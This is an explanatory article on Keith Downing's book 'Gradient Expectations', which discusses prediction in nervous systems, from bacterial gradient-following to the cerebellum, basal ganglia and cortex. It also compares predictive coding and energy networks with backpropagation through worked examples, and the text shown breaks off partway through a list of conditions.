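# Keith Downing's "Gradient Expectations": prediction in brains and neural networks

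## The book, its author and its readers

*Gradient Expectations: Structure, Origins, and Synthesis of Predictive Neural Networks* (2023) is a book by Keith L. Downing, professor of artificial intelligence at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Downing argues that prediction is widespread in nervous systems and that it grew out of simple circuits that measure change. He also argues that artificial neural networks could come to predict in much the same way, through simulated evolution and through learning from local signals.

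The idea that the brain is a prediction machine predates the book. The textbook chapter *Our Predictive Brains* presents the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, as stacked networks whose main function is to predict what will happen next. Downing adopts this idea with reservations, and also asks what the predictive circuits evolved from and whether a computer could grow similar ones.

### Units, weights and gradients

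An artificial neural network consists of units, each holding a number called its activity. Connections join the units, and each connection has an adjustable strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activity. Units are usually arranged in layers, with data entering at one end and an answer leaving at the other.

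A gradient is how much one quantity changes when another changes. Downing (2024), in *Gradient Expectations*, a set of lecture slides that shares the book's title, applies the word very broadly, to how nutrients vary with a bacterium's location, a stock price with time, and a network's error with one of its weights. Training uses the last of these. Suppose that raising a weight by 0.01 raises the network's error by 0.02. The gradient is then 2, so the weight should go down, and lowering it by 0.02 should cut the error by about 0.04. This figure is approximate because the gradient itself changes as the weight does. Training repeats this adjustment for every weight, over many examples. The example also explains the book's title because, as Downing points out on the slides, a gradient gives an expectation, here of the network's error after the change.

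Backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, finds all the gradients in one backward sweep, which is far faster than nudging millions of weights one at a time. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying the local rates of change along each path and adding up the paths. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, this kind of gradient descent is still in effect the universal standard for leading models. Downing does not dispute its success, but he objects on the 2024 slides that a connection deep in the network changes in response to an error many connections away, which he considers biologically implausible. He prefers local learning, in which a connection changes using only signals available at that connection and the two units it joins.

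In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of another, usually the one below. Each layer passes on only the prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual activity. Downing proposes predictive coding as a local substitute for backpropagation.

### The road to the book

Downing worked on computer simulation before he turned to brains. *Curriculum Vitae* (Downing, 2012) lists a mathematics degree from Bucknell University and a 1990 doctorate from the University of Oregon on computer reasoning about the circulatory system. He then worked on automatic control and environmental modelling at SINTEF, a research institute in Trondheim. In the late 1990s he simulated the evolution of aquatic ecosystems and tested the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help to regulate their planet's environment. His background in control shows in the book, which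 has a section on control and prediction and another on how a standard engineering controller might have arisen in biology.

Downing now works in bio-inspired AI, which borrows methods from evolution and the nervous system. NTNU's staff page *Keith L. Downing* lists his main interest as the emergence of life and intelligence, both natural and artificial. On his homepage, *Keith Downing*, he describes a technique in which a program evolves genomes that serve as recipes for growing neural networks. The networks steer simple simulated organisms, and natural selection acts on the organisms.

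Prediction first appeared in the titles of Downing's papers in 2005. His fullest early treatment of it is *Predictive Models in the Brain* (Downing 2008), a manuscript that *Connection Science* published in 2009. It reviews models of five brain systems and sorts them by the kind of prediction they support. In declarative prediction, the brain state that represents one event triggers the state that represents the next, so an animal that sees lightning enters its "thunder" state before any thunder occurs. In procedural prediction, only the behaviour is predictive. Downing's example is a monkey that covers its ears after a flash. Any flash would trigger this response, and nothing in the monkey's brain represents thunder in particular, but an observer would be convinced that the monkey expected thunder.

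Downing assigned the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, which handle skilled movement and learning from reward, to procedural prediction. He assigned the hippocampus (memory and navigation), the neocortex, and the loop between cortex and thalamus to declarative prediction. Connections in the procedural regions run mostly forward, in parallel tracks from situations to actions, while the declarative regions have many connections that loop back, so one pattern of activity can trigger another in the same tissue.

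In *Neural Predictive Mechanisms and Their Role in Cognitive Incrementalism*, Downing (2012) explains how the declarative circuit learns to predict one stimulus from another. Stimulus A makes its detector fire. If a higher neuron X fires at about the same time, the link from A's detector to X strengthens. This is Hebbian learning, a local rule that strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. X also sends weak signals down to many other detectors. When stimulus B arrives, its detector fires strongly and the link from X to that detector strengthens, while X's links to inactive detectors weaken. After enough repetitions, A alone activates X, and X activates B's detector even when B is absent. This process doesn't need an error signal from the output end of a network. Downing was already working with local learning more than a decade before the book.

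The same paper, published in *New Ideas in Psychology* in 2013, sets out what Downing calls a naive argument for cognitive incrementalism, the view that thinking arises directly from sensing and moving. In this argument, complex movement requires prediction, procedural prediction consists of mappings from situations to actions, and those mappings make up the basic common sense on which reasoning rests. The conclusion is that the demands of movement gave us cognition. Anyone tempted to overstate the book's thesis would benefit from reading this argument.

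Downing accepts the first step of the argument because brains act with a delay. Sensing and processing take time, so a brain that starts an action at time T is using information about the world at T − δ₁ − δ₂, and the action takes effect at T + δ₃. A rule that works must therefore suit a world that is δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ later than the evidence for it. The argument fails at the step from skill to common sense, because what the cerebellum learns about a golf swing is implicit in its wiring and can't be inspected consciously. Downing suggests that a golfer would probably have to watch herself on video and guess what her body had learned.

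Downing suggests that evolution may have reused the machinery of navigation for thought. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and on a familiar route they begin to fire before the animal gets there. In a corridor, mice use two different cells for the same spot, one for each direction of travel. After they have explored an open arena, a single cell fires at a given spot whatever direction they approach from. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki likened this to forming a concept, a thought that can be reached by many paths. Downing builds on the comparison but rightly treats the evolutionary link only as a possibility, since a resemblance between two processes is weak evidence that one grew out of the other.

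Downing's first book, *Intelligence Emerging* (2015), dealt with search and adaptation in evolving neural systems. His 2024 slides compare the two books as accounts of problem solving, which he divides into generating candidate solutions and testing them. He labels the first book "emergence", where generation is random and testing is ruthless, and the second "prediction", where adaptive expectations make the generation itself intelligent. Read this way, the 2023 book is a sequel about how random search could produce creatures that use prediction to guide their own searches.

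### How much Downing claims

The strongest claims for prediction in Downing's work mostly come from other people. Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist, called prediction most likely the "ultimate and most common of all global brain functions", and the computer scientist Jeff Hawkins treated it as the proof of intelligence. Downing replied in 2008 that prediction seemed important, "but probably as one of many vital functions". He described two conclusions that the evidence could support. One is that prediction is the basis of all neural function and drove the brain's evolution. The other is that general-purpose neural parts happen to serve prediction among other tasks, and prediction has no special place. He took an "intermediate stance" that viewing brain regions as predictors is a very useful way to study both their origins and how they work now.

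Later material varies in how strongly it states this position. The publisher's one-sentence summary says that Downing "investigates the notion that the brain's primary function is prediction", without asserting that the notion is true. Downing's 2024 slides on the book open with the heading "The Brain = A Prediction Machine ??", and near the end he writes, "Everything is not prediction, but prediction is everywhere."

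For a general audience he has been less guarded. *AI & I* (Downing, 2024), a lecture on the field as a whole, includes a slide headed "Prediction = The Core of Intelligence". The text below the heading is all quotations, from Llinás, Hawkins and the philosopher Andy Clark. A public lecture in Tromsø the following year had a similar title, *Prediction at the Core of both Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (UiT, 2025). But the slides from that week, *Prediction in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Downing, 2025), omit "the Core" from the title and end with the concession that prediction "may not be the basis of all intelligence", although "it pops up a lot".

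Downing should be judged on the claim that predictive mechanisms occur throughout the brain and are a productive thing to look for, which is much weaker than the claim that the brain does nothing but predict. In 2008, however, he left open the possibility, which he took from Llinás, that every other brain function descends from machinery that first served prediction, and he thought neuroscience could not settle the question. The 2024 slides also use "prediction" broadly, to cover both forecasts and estimates of a present value that the system cannot observe directly, such as an average over neighbouring cells. A broader definition makes prediction easier to find throughout the brain but makes finding it less informative.

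### Contents, readership and reception

The eight chapters go from ideas to biology to machines. Chapter 1 introduces the link between movement and prediction, and chapter 2 introduces the concepts of errors, goals, gradients, averages and control. Chapter 3 covers the biology, from bacteria that follow gradients to the cerebellum, hippocampus and basal ganglia, and keeps the old distinction between procedural and declarative prediction. Chapter 4 is about energy networks, which learn by lowering a single quantity that measures conflict between unit activities and connection weights. Chapter 5 covers predictive coding, and chapter 6 considers how evolution and development could have produced predictive brains. Chapter 7, the longest in the distributor's listing, surveys attempts to evolve artificial predictive networks and ends with Downing's own model, D'Arcy, and chapter 8 concludes the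 book.

The book's contents suggest that it is for people with some technical training. Readers need calculus for backpropagation and probability for the energy networks. They need rather more probability for the section on variational free energy, which Downing writes on the 2024 slides as a sum of logarithms and divergences between probability distributions. The hardest part will probably be the neuroanatomy for a machine-learning student and the fourth chapter for a neuroscientist. Someone with neither background could still get the general idea from the opening chapters. The headings, at least, are informal, and include "I'm a Doctor, Not a Connectionist" and "Schrodinger's Frozen Duck".

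Downing's *Gradient Expectations* is free to read. Its library record lists a Creative Commons BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence, which lets people copy and share the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author and do not distribute altered versions. MIT News reported in *MIT Press's Direct to Open (D2O) opens access to 82 new books* (2023) that 322 libraries paid fees under a scheme called Direct to Open so that MIT Press could release all its 2023 scholarly monographs and edited collections openly. Price (2023) reprinted the publisher's list, which includes Downing's book, in *MIT Press's Direct to Open (D2O) Achieves Second Year Goal*. The paperback came out on 18 July 2023 at $60.

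Downing's slides include endorsements of the book from two scholars. Clark, of the University of Sussex, wrote that it "explains the buzz about brains as engines of prediction". Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont called Downing's reach "omnidirectional" and praised how he connects deep learning with neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Clark is hardly neutral, since Downing quotes Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) as a source for the thesis and took the term "cognitive incrementalism" from an earlier book by Clark. Searches on the title turned up no independent review, though a specialist journal may have published one.

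## How measuring change becomes prediction

In the first three chapters of *Gradient Expectations*, Downing argues that animals need prediction because they move, and that even very simple organisms get a crude version of it by measuring change. He repeats the argument in his 2024 slides, and his 2008 and 2012 papers cover the neuroscience in more detail.

### Acting on old information

The delays in sensing and acting are long enough to matter. According to *The Cerebellum as a Time-delayed Adaptive Filter* (2025), a blog post about motor control, signals reach the cerebellum 100 to 150 milliseconds late, and its commands take another 100 milliseconds to reach the muscles. With a realistic lag of 0.2 seconds, an animal running at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres before its muscles respond, so a branch it saw 0.5 metres ahead is by then only 0.1 metres away.

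An animal that sits still has the same lag, but its surroundings usually change less in a fifth of a second. On the 2024 slides, Downing contrasts a slow world with a fast one. In the slow world, an agent can read state X and respond while X still holds. In the fast world, the environment has already changed to state Y, so the agent has to estimate Y from X and respond to the estimate. He concludes that "mobile agents need prediction".

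In an earlier set of slides, *Exploring Neural Mechanisms for Prediction*, Downing (2011) summarised Llinás's version of this idea as "You only need a brain if you move". The standard illustration is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, then attaches itself to one spot and is popularly said to eat its own brain, though adults do have a simple nervous system. The example concerns movement in general rather than prediction, since a swimming larva needs nerves to coordinate its muscles whether or not it predicts anything.

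The delay doesn't show that a moving animal internally represents the later state of the world, since a reflex that evolution has tuned to start early would work just as well. Downing allows for this with the idea of implicit prediction, in which behaviour anticipates the future by following a gradient, without any stored forecast.

### Gradients and averages as forecasts

The cheapest forecast in Downing's argument assumes that the latest change will repeat itself:

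next value = present value + (present value − previous value)

Suppose an animal measures a food concentration of 10 and then 12. Adding the latest change to the current reading gives a forecast of 14. If the next reading is 14, the forecast after that is 16, but the animal has passed the richest spot and the reading is 13. The forecast is wrong by 3, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by only 1. The next forecast is 13 − 1 = 12, which is right if the concentration keeps falling at the same rate.

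Downing calls gradients "amazingly accurate" predictors, which is true only when trends last longer than the interval between readings. The error always equals the difference between one change and the next. In the example, the change went from +2 to −1, so the error is 3.

Noise causes a different problem. If the true level is a steady 10 and one reading is 11, the gradient rule forecasts 12, doubling the error. Downing's second predictor, averaging, forecasts 10.25 from the last four readings. It smooths out noise but lags behind a real trend. He points out that neurons are well suited to averaging because they add up signals from many sources over time and gradually leak what they have accumulated.

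### How a bacterium measures change

A bacterium such as *E. coli* either swims in a fairly straight line or tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It finds food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. Downing explains that as the bacterium moves, it experiences differences between places as changes over time, which it can detect with receptors in a single location.

When an attractant such as a sugar binds to the bacterium's receptors, it quickly lowers the activity of a kinase, an enzyme that promotes tumbling, so the bacterium keeps swimming. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors. This methylation pushes kinase activity back up. If the concentration of attractant stays constant, methylation offsets the initial drop and the bacterium returns to its usual rate of tumbling, whatever the concentration.

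The amount of methylation therefore acts as a short-term memory of the recent concentration. In a simplified model, the tendency to tumble equals a baseline plus the remembered concentration minus the present one. If the remembered level is 10 and the concentration rises to 12, the tendency falls by 2 and the bacterium keeps swimming. Once the memory reaches 12, the tendency returns to baseline. If the concentration then drops to 11, the tendency rises by 1 and the bacterium tumbles sooner. The bacterium does all this without computing a future concentration, and it benefits only because a direction that has been improving usually keeps improving over a few seconds.

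### Three neural circuits for the same job

Neurons can make this comparison too, and Downing describes three ways. One is habituation, in which a sensory neuron A excites a neuron B, which gradually stops responding to a constant input. B fires again only when A's activity exceeds its earlier level. Downing cites Larsch and colleagues (2015) for the claim that the nematode *C. elegans* navigates this way.

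Delayed inhibition uses two paths from A to an output neuron. One path excites the output directly. The other takes longer because it runs through an intermediate neuron, which inhibits the output. The output therefore receives A's present activity minus its activity a moment earlier. If A's activity goes 10, 10, 14, 14, the output from the second step on is 0, 4, 0.

In synaptic depression, activity in A temporarily weakens the synapses from A to the output, so a sustained signal fades and a fresh increase gets through.

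All three circuits are better at signaling increases than decreases, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the sensory cortex, describes the same constraint for neurons that signal prediction errors. A neuron with a high resting rate can signal a negative error by firing more slowly. Where resting rates are low, positive and negative errors may need separate populations of neurons.

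These circuits compute only the change, which is the second half of Downing's formula. A later stage must add it to the present value to produce a forecast. An animal that only has to decide whether to keep going can skip the addition, because the sign of the change is enough.

### From control to prediction

Engineers combine present values, changes and sums in the PID controller, which runs thermostats, industrial plants and many robots. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. At each moment the controller computes the error e, the gap between the goal and the actual state, and sets its output u by the formula

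u = P·e + I·Σe + D·(Δe/Δt)

where P, I and D are constants that the engineer chooses. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the sum of all errors so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

A room has a target of 20 degrees and readings of 16, 17 and 18 at one-minute intervals, so the errors are 4, 3 and 2. With P = 1, I = 0.1 and D = 1, the heating output is 2 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.9. The last term reduces the heating because the gap is closing, which helps prevent overshooting. The middle term, based on the sum of the errors, adds heating to make up for a gap that persists.

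The same quantities can produce a forecast. Adding the present error to its latest change gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the room should be at 19 degrees a minute later. Downing writes the predicted error as a weighted combination of the present error, its rate of change and an average of past errors. He then suggests that neural circuits that evolved for control "could be reused for prediction", and he repeated this on his 2025 slides.

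The mathematics makes reuse plausible, but it can't show that evolution took that route. Natural selection would have had to retune the constants and connect the output to something else, because a controller outputs an action while a predictor outputs an estimate. It is also unclear whether control came before prediction. *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024) starts from theories in which neurons mainly optimise prediction and extends them by treating the individual neuron as a controller. This work supports a close relation between the two functions but doesn't settle their order.

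The neuroscientist Romain Brette would reject the comparison. In *The Brain, In Theory*, he argues that engineering concepts such as control are poorly suited to biological cognition because nobody engineered living things to a plan. Downing can answer that he is describing what a circuit does and that natural selection could have produced that circuit. But an engineer supplies the goal that a PID controller needs, so anyone who finds such a controller in a brain has to explain where its goal comes from.

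### Prediction in four brain regions

The cerebellum comes closest to a controller. In Downing's 2008 account, signals from the senses and the cortex travel to its granule cells along fibres with different delays, so a single cell can respond to a combination of events from different moments. In his example, a baseball outfielder sees the batter swing at time zero, sees the ball's direction at 50 milliseconds, hears the crack of the bat at 250 and feels slippery turf at 300. Together, these events trigger commands at 500 milliseconds to turn towards the ball's destination and plant the feet more vertically.

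Granule cells pass the context to Purkinje cells, which shape the movement. If the movement goes badly, other fibres carry back an error signal that weakens the connections responsible. The signal arrives late, but a synapse is most open to change about 100 milliseconds after it was active, so the correction tends to reach the synapse that contributed to the error. Rules linking context to movement fade if they suit only past conditions, because they give poor results, and this leaves rules that suit the conditions expected when the muscles move.

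In *The Cerebellum as a Time-delayed Adaptive Filter*, Ignacio Abadía and colleagues tested this idea on a robot arm. They used a network of simulated spiking neurons, modelled on the cerebellum, to control the arm over Wi-Fi with a varying delay. The network outperformed both a PID controller and a conventional artificial network. This is good evidence that cerebellum-like learning can cope with delays, though an experiment on a robot can't show that real cerebellums work this way.

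The basal ganglia predict reward. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by giving each state a value V, its estimate of the reward still to come. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = reward + V(new state) − V(old state)

The full formula also multiplies V(new state) by a discount factor, usually a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey receives juice worth 1, and after many trials the light has a value of 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the monkey moves from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, and δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

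Neurons that release dopamine behave much like δ. They respond to unexpected rewards and to new cues, but they don't respond to rewards that a cue has predicted, and their firing dips when an expected reward is missing. Downing explains the subtraction by delayed inhibition. A fast path excites the dopamine neurons according to the new state's value, and a slower path inhibits them according to the old state's value. The circuit is the same as before, except that its input is now a prediction, which is why Downing titles this part of chapter 3 "Gradients of Predictions in the Basal Ganglia". The evidence for the dopamine signal is much stronger than for this wiring. Downing noted in 2008 that descriptions of the connections in the basal ganglia vary considerably.

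In one model of the hippocampus that Downing reviewed, an area called CA3 generates the expected situation, while a neighbouring area, CA1, receives the actual one. Mismatches between the two drive learning in CA3. Downing's 2012 paper adds a mechanism for looking ahead along a route. Slow theta waves, at 6 to 10 cycles per second, carry faster gamma waves, at 40 to 100 cycles per second, and each gamma peak can activate the place cell for the next location. At 8 theta cycles and 60 gamma cycles per second, about seven locations fit into one theta wave. The sequence starts from the animal's present position and continues through the locations ahead.

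In the neocortex, higher areas send expectations down to lower areas, which send sensory signals up. Downing follows Hawkins in supposing that a surprising signal travels up until it reaches a level whose expectations match it. He argues that expectations come to be about the future because signals take time to go up and come back down. The expectation triggered by one input therefore arrives with the next input, and the cortex learns to link the two.

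### Separate stores of knowledge

Procedural prediction in the basal ganglia can look just like declarative prediction to an observer. In another of Downing's examples from 2008, an animal learns to pass through states X, Y and Z to reach a reward. In his model of the basal ganglia, the animal has learned only that each state is good to be in and what to do there, though an observer would say that it knows the sequence. The action it takes in Y "just happens" to lead to Z, and nothing in the system links Y to Z.

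In both papers, Downing seriously doubts that a single body of predictive knowledge could serve both movement and thought. The basal ganglia help people memorise songs, for instance, but he observes that a singer can often recall the fourth line only by singing the first three. To reason, people need to reach the same knowledge from many starting points. Downing accepts that action and cognition may share neural designs and ways of learning, but he considers this separate from whether one can use what the other has learned.

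His doubt limits the movement argument. The need to act in time explains why procedural prediction would evolve, but gives no reason to expect the looping connections that declarative prediction depends on.

### Is the word "prediction" stretched too far?

Weather forecasts depend entirely on present and past measurements, so the fact that a bacterium's tumbling depends entirely on present and past concentrations doesn't show that it only reacts. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, offers a more useful test by tying what a representation is about to the agent's capacity to evaluate and reshape its own representations. If rising sugar began to lead towards poison, a rat might learn to avoid the sugar. A bacterium would keep swimming up the gradient, and only natural selection could change the rule, so by this test it doesn't predict.

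The bacterium comes closer to predicting under Aizenbud and colleagues' definition. They define a prediction as an internal model's estimate of a "teaching signal", the real-world data that the estimate should match. The difference between the estimate and the signal quickly corrects the current representation and slowly corrects the model. Methylation resembles an estimate of the present concentration, and a mismatch both changes the bacterium's behaviour and adjusts the methylation to match the concentration. But the bacterium lacks the slow correction that improves the model itself.

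This definition doesn't mention the future, so Downing isn't alone in counting estimates of the present as predictions. But it does require a comparison, so a neuron that averages its neighbours' activity without comparing the result to anything is only summarising its input.

Downing noticed a similar problem in his own material. Some models of the loop between cortex and thalamus link successive stages in perceiving a single object, such as registering an elephant's bulk and trunk before its finer details. Downing pointed out that the details were in view all along, so the "prediction" is only about what the brain will process next. In 2012 he conceded that such models blur the distinction between prediction and ordinary association.

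Downing's best reply would be to call bacterial navigation and simple averaging precursors of prediction. The book's account of origins would still hold, because it depends on the same operation, subtracting the past from the present, appearing first in simple organisms and later in circuits that learn. An experiment can also distinguish a precursor from actual prediction. If a tone is missing from a regular series, a neuron that merely habituates has nothing to respond to, but a neuron that signals prediction errors should respond to the gap. The dip in dopamine when expected juice fails to arrive is such a response, so the basal ganglia pass this test, which the bacterium would fail.

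### What researchers know about the sensory cortex

The evidence on the cortex is more mixed. Aizenbud and colleagues, a group of more than fifty researchers, find agreement that top-down inputs and inhibitory neurons shape the cortex's responses to mismatches, which are stimuli that violate a learned pattern. They find disagreement about how the hierarchy of areas differs between species and whether a given cortical layer does the same job in vision as in other senses. Researchers also don't know which layers and cell types generate predictions and compute errors. Some theories place the errors in dedicated neurons, and others in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs.

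These open questions matter for Downing because his 2008 account of the cortex assigned specific roles to its layers, with sensory input arriving mainly at layer 4 and expectations at layer 1. His general claim that the cortex compares expectations with input is better supported than these layer assignments.

Habituation also makes the experiments hard to interpret. A neuron that has habituated to a repeated tone will respond strongly to a new one, and so will a neuron that signals a prediction error. Aizenbud and colleagues therefore propose to record from mice and primates during several kinds of mismatch, including stimuli that break a sequence, stimuli that don't fit the animal's own movement, and omissions. They want to know whether the same mechanisms handle them all.

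Mark Sprevak, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries that supporters can shield predictive coding from evidence against it. If the cortex responds weakly to an expected stimulus, a supporter can say that the prediction cancelled the input, and if it responds strongly, that attention amplified the response by raising the precision of the errors (the reliability the brain assigns to them), so either result fits the theory. *Looking Ahead (2025)*, a book on the predictive mind, describes a movement that tries to explain all mental processes within one framework, and a theory that broad gives its supporters many ways to explain away contrary results. Aizenbud and colleagues name refutability as one of their aims and plan to share their recordings so that other groups can test rival models on the same data. The test will be fair only if the modellers fix the precision before they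 see the results.

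## Predictive coding as a local alternative to backpropagation

If brains compute prediction errors, they could also learn from them, and so could artificial networks. Chapters 4 and 5 of Downing's book explore this possibility, first with energy networks and then with predictive coding. His 2024 slides outline the argument, beginning with what he thinks is wrong with backpropagation.

### The trouble with long-distance gradients

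An example network has three units in a chain: an input, a hidden unit and an output. Each unit passes on what it receives, the input is 1, both weights are 0.5 and the target is 1. The hidden activity is then 0.5 and the output is 0.25, which is 0.75 below the target.

Backpropagation gives each unit an error term δ. At the output, δ is the target minus the output, here 0.75. For an earlier unit j,

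δ_j = f′(x_j) · Σ_k δ_k w_jk

where the sum covers every unit k that j sends to, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and f′ is the slope of the unit's activation function f (always 1 in this chain). The hidden unit's δ is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Each weight then changes by the learning rate times the sending unit's output times the receiving unit's δ. That gives 1 × 0.375 for the first weight and 0.5 × 0.75 for the second, so both updates are 0.375 times the learning rate.

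The first weight's update depends on the second weight and on the error at the output, and neither is present at the first connection. In a deeper network, it would depend on every weight along every path to the output. Downing therefore finds backpropagation biologically implausible, though he credits its "long-distance gradients" with AI's recent success. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, notes that chemicals such as dopamine reach many synapses at once, but neuroscientists don't believe these signals are specific enough to convey each neuron's share of the error.

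Feedback connections could carry the δ values backwards, making every update local. But Rosenbaum points out that each would then need the same strength as the matching forward connection, which is also implausible in a brain. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, set out four requirements for a plausible alternative. Each neuron should compute only from its own weighted inputs, and each synapse should change based only on the two neurons it joins and perhaps a chemical signal. The network should need as little outside control as possible, and its wiring should resemble that of the cortex.

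### Energy networks

Downing's first alternative replaces the output error with energy, which he defines on the slides as

E = −Σ x_j x_k w_jk

with activities between −1 and 1. Two active units joined by a positive weight lower the energy, and two active units joined by a negative weight raise it, so high energy means that activities and weights conflict. The gradient of E with respect to a single weight w_ab is −x_a x_b. Moving down this gradient gives the rule

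Δw_ab = λ x_a x_b

where λ is the learning rate. This is Hebbian learning, and Downing calls it "very Hebbian, very biological". The gradient of a quantity that belongs to the whole network turns out to need only the two activities at the connection.

On its own, however, the rule increases the weight between two units without limit if they are always active together, and the energy falls forever. The Boltzmann machine, which Downing covers in chapter 4, adds a step that raises energy. It is a network of units that switch randomly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−E). Training should make patterns from the data probable, but probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the energy of all patterns equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. Training therefore also has to raise the energy of the patterns the network produces when it runs without data.

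Hinton (2024), in the slides for his Nobel lecture, describes how to obtain those patterns by "letting the network dream". Every unit starts in a random state. The program then repeatedly picks a unit, adds up its input and updates it, so that a large positive input nearly always turns the unit on and a large negative one nearly always turns it off. Once the network approaches equilibrium, the visible units show an image that the network has generated. The learning rule subtracts what happens in these dreams:

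Δw_ab = λ (average of x_a x_b with data − average of x_a x_b when dreaming)

If two units are on together 70% of the time with data and 50% of the time in dreams, the weight between them rises by 0.2λ. Learning stops when the two percentages match.

Downing treats the dreams as predictions and writes that learning "remains Hebbian" across the different energy networks. This is true of the first term, but the second weakens connections between units that are active together, which is the reverse of Hebbian learning. Both terms are local, but something has to switch the network between the two phases, and the network takes time to reach equilibrium.

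Free energy extends this approach to a network that is uncertain about what caused its input. Downing's slides give several forms of free energy, including surprise plus divergence. Surprise is −ln p(d), where p(d) is the probability that the network's model assigns to the sensory data d. Divergence measures how far the network's beliefs about the causes of d are from the best beliefs its model allows. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things keep free energy low by both perceiving and acting. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. If the probabilities follow bell curves of fixed, equal width and the network settles on a single best guess, free energy reduces to half the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus a constant, which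 makes predictive coding an energy network whose energy is prediction error.

### From still images to labelled examples

The tutorial *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) traces predictive coding to Peter Elias's work on signal compression in the 1950s. A sender can save capacity by transmitting only what the receiver could not have predicted. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied the idea to the visual cortex. In their model, a higher level adjusts its activity to reduce the error from the level below, and the weights then change so that the next prediction starts out more accurate.

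The blog post *Basic mathematics of predictive coding* explains that Rao and Ballard designed their predictive coding model for a single still image, shown over many time steps until the activity settles, so the model doesn't forecast anything. Its weights come to encode features of images. Later versions add expectations about time for use with video.

Whittington and Bogacz adapted the hierarchy to supervised learning, in which every input comes with a correct answer. They put the input at the top and the answer at the bottom, so predictions run from input to answer. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the senses feed the bottom level. Their example is a child learning the sounds of letters. The top level stands for areas that have already processed the letter's shape, and the bottom level for the auditory cortex, which receives the sound.

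Each unit j has an activity x_j and a partner unit that holds its prediction error. With all variances set to 1, the error is

ε_j = x_j − Σ_i w_ij f(x_i)

which is the unit's activity minus the prediction from the units i before it. During training the input and the answer stay fixed while the other activities settle according to

rate of change of x_j = −ε_j + f′(x_j) · Σ_k ε_k w_jk

The first term pulls the unit towards what the previous layer predicts, and the second pushes it towards a value that would help it predict the next layer. Once the activities stop changing, each weight is updated by

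Δw_ij = λ ε_j f(x_i)

At that point the rate of change is zero, so

ε_j = f′(x_j) · Σ_k ε_k w_jk

This is backpropagation's formula with ε in place of δ. It holds when the two influences on each unit balance, so the network needs no separate backward sweep to compute ε. The feedback weights still have to match the forward ones, but Whittington and Bogacz's rule changes both by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal.

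### The same chain under predictive coding

In the three-unit chain, the hidden unit's error is x − 0.5 and the output's error is 1 − 0.5x, where x is the hidden activity. The chain settles when the hidden error is half the output error, which happens at x = 0.8, with errors of 0.3 and 0.6. The weight updates are then 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Backpropagation gives 0.375 for both.

The formula is the same, but the numbers differ because the hidden activity has moved from 0.5 to 0.8. Whittington and Bogacz show that the gap closes when the network already predicts well, since the activities then hardly move. It also closes if the model assigns a large variance to the output. The output error is divided by this variance, so the answer changes the activities in the rest of the network less. The last column below uses a variance of 100 and multiplies the errors by 100 afterwards to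 compensate.

| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding | Predictive coding, output variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Hidden error | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.374 |
| Output error | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.748 |
| First weight's update | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.374 |
| Second weight's update | 0.375 | 0.48 | 0.377 |

Whittington and Bogacz admit that learning from very small errors is less plausible biologically, so the match with backpropagation comes at a cost.

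The mismatch may not be a defect. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Song and colleagues relate predictive coding to target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of a gradient. In the chain, 0.8 works like a target for the hidden unit. The network first finds activities that fit the desired output, then adjusts its weights toward producing them. Millidge and colleagues call this order prospective configuration. With a learning rate of 0.1, predictive coding raises the chain's output from 0.25 to about 0.290 and backpropagation raises it to about 0.289, so neither has a real advantage here.

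### The 2017 experiments

Whittington and Bogacz tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their networks had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and 10 outputs. They compared backpropagation with predictive coding at output variances of 1 and 100, ran each version ten times from different starting weights, and allowed 20 settling steps per update. All the networks eventually classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.7% to 1.8% of the validation images.

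In his slides, Downing fairly describes the result as "respectable classification abilities". The experiment showed that local errors can train a network with two hidden layers about as well as backpropagation can. But MNIST was already an easy test in 2017, so matching backpropagation on it is weak evidence that local errors would do as well on harder problems.

### Exact equivalence and what it costs

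Salvatori, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding*, proved that a modified form of predictive coding can reproduce backpropagation's updates exactly in any neural network. Their proof requires four conditions:

- The network first runs forward from the input, so that every hidden error starts at zero.
- Activities change with a step size of exactly 1.
- Each layer's weights change at one particular step, when the error first reaches them.
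- All paths between any two connected units have the same length.

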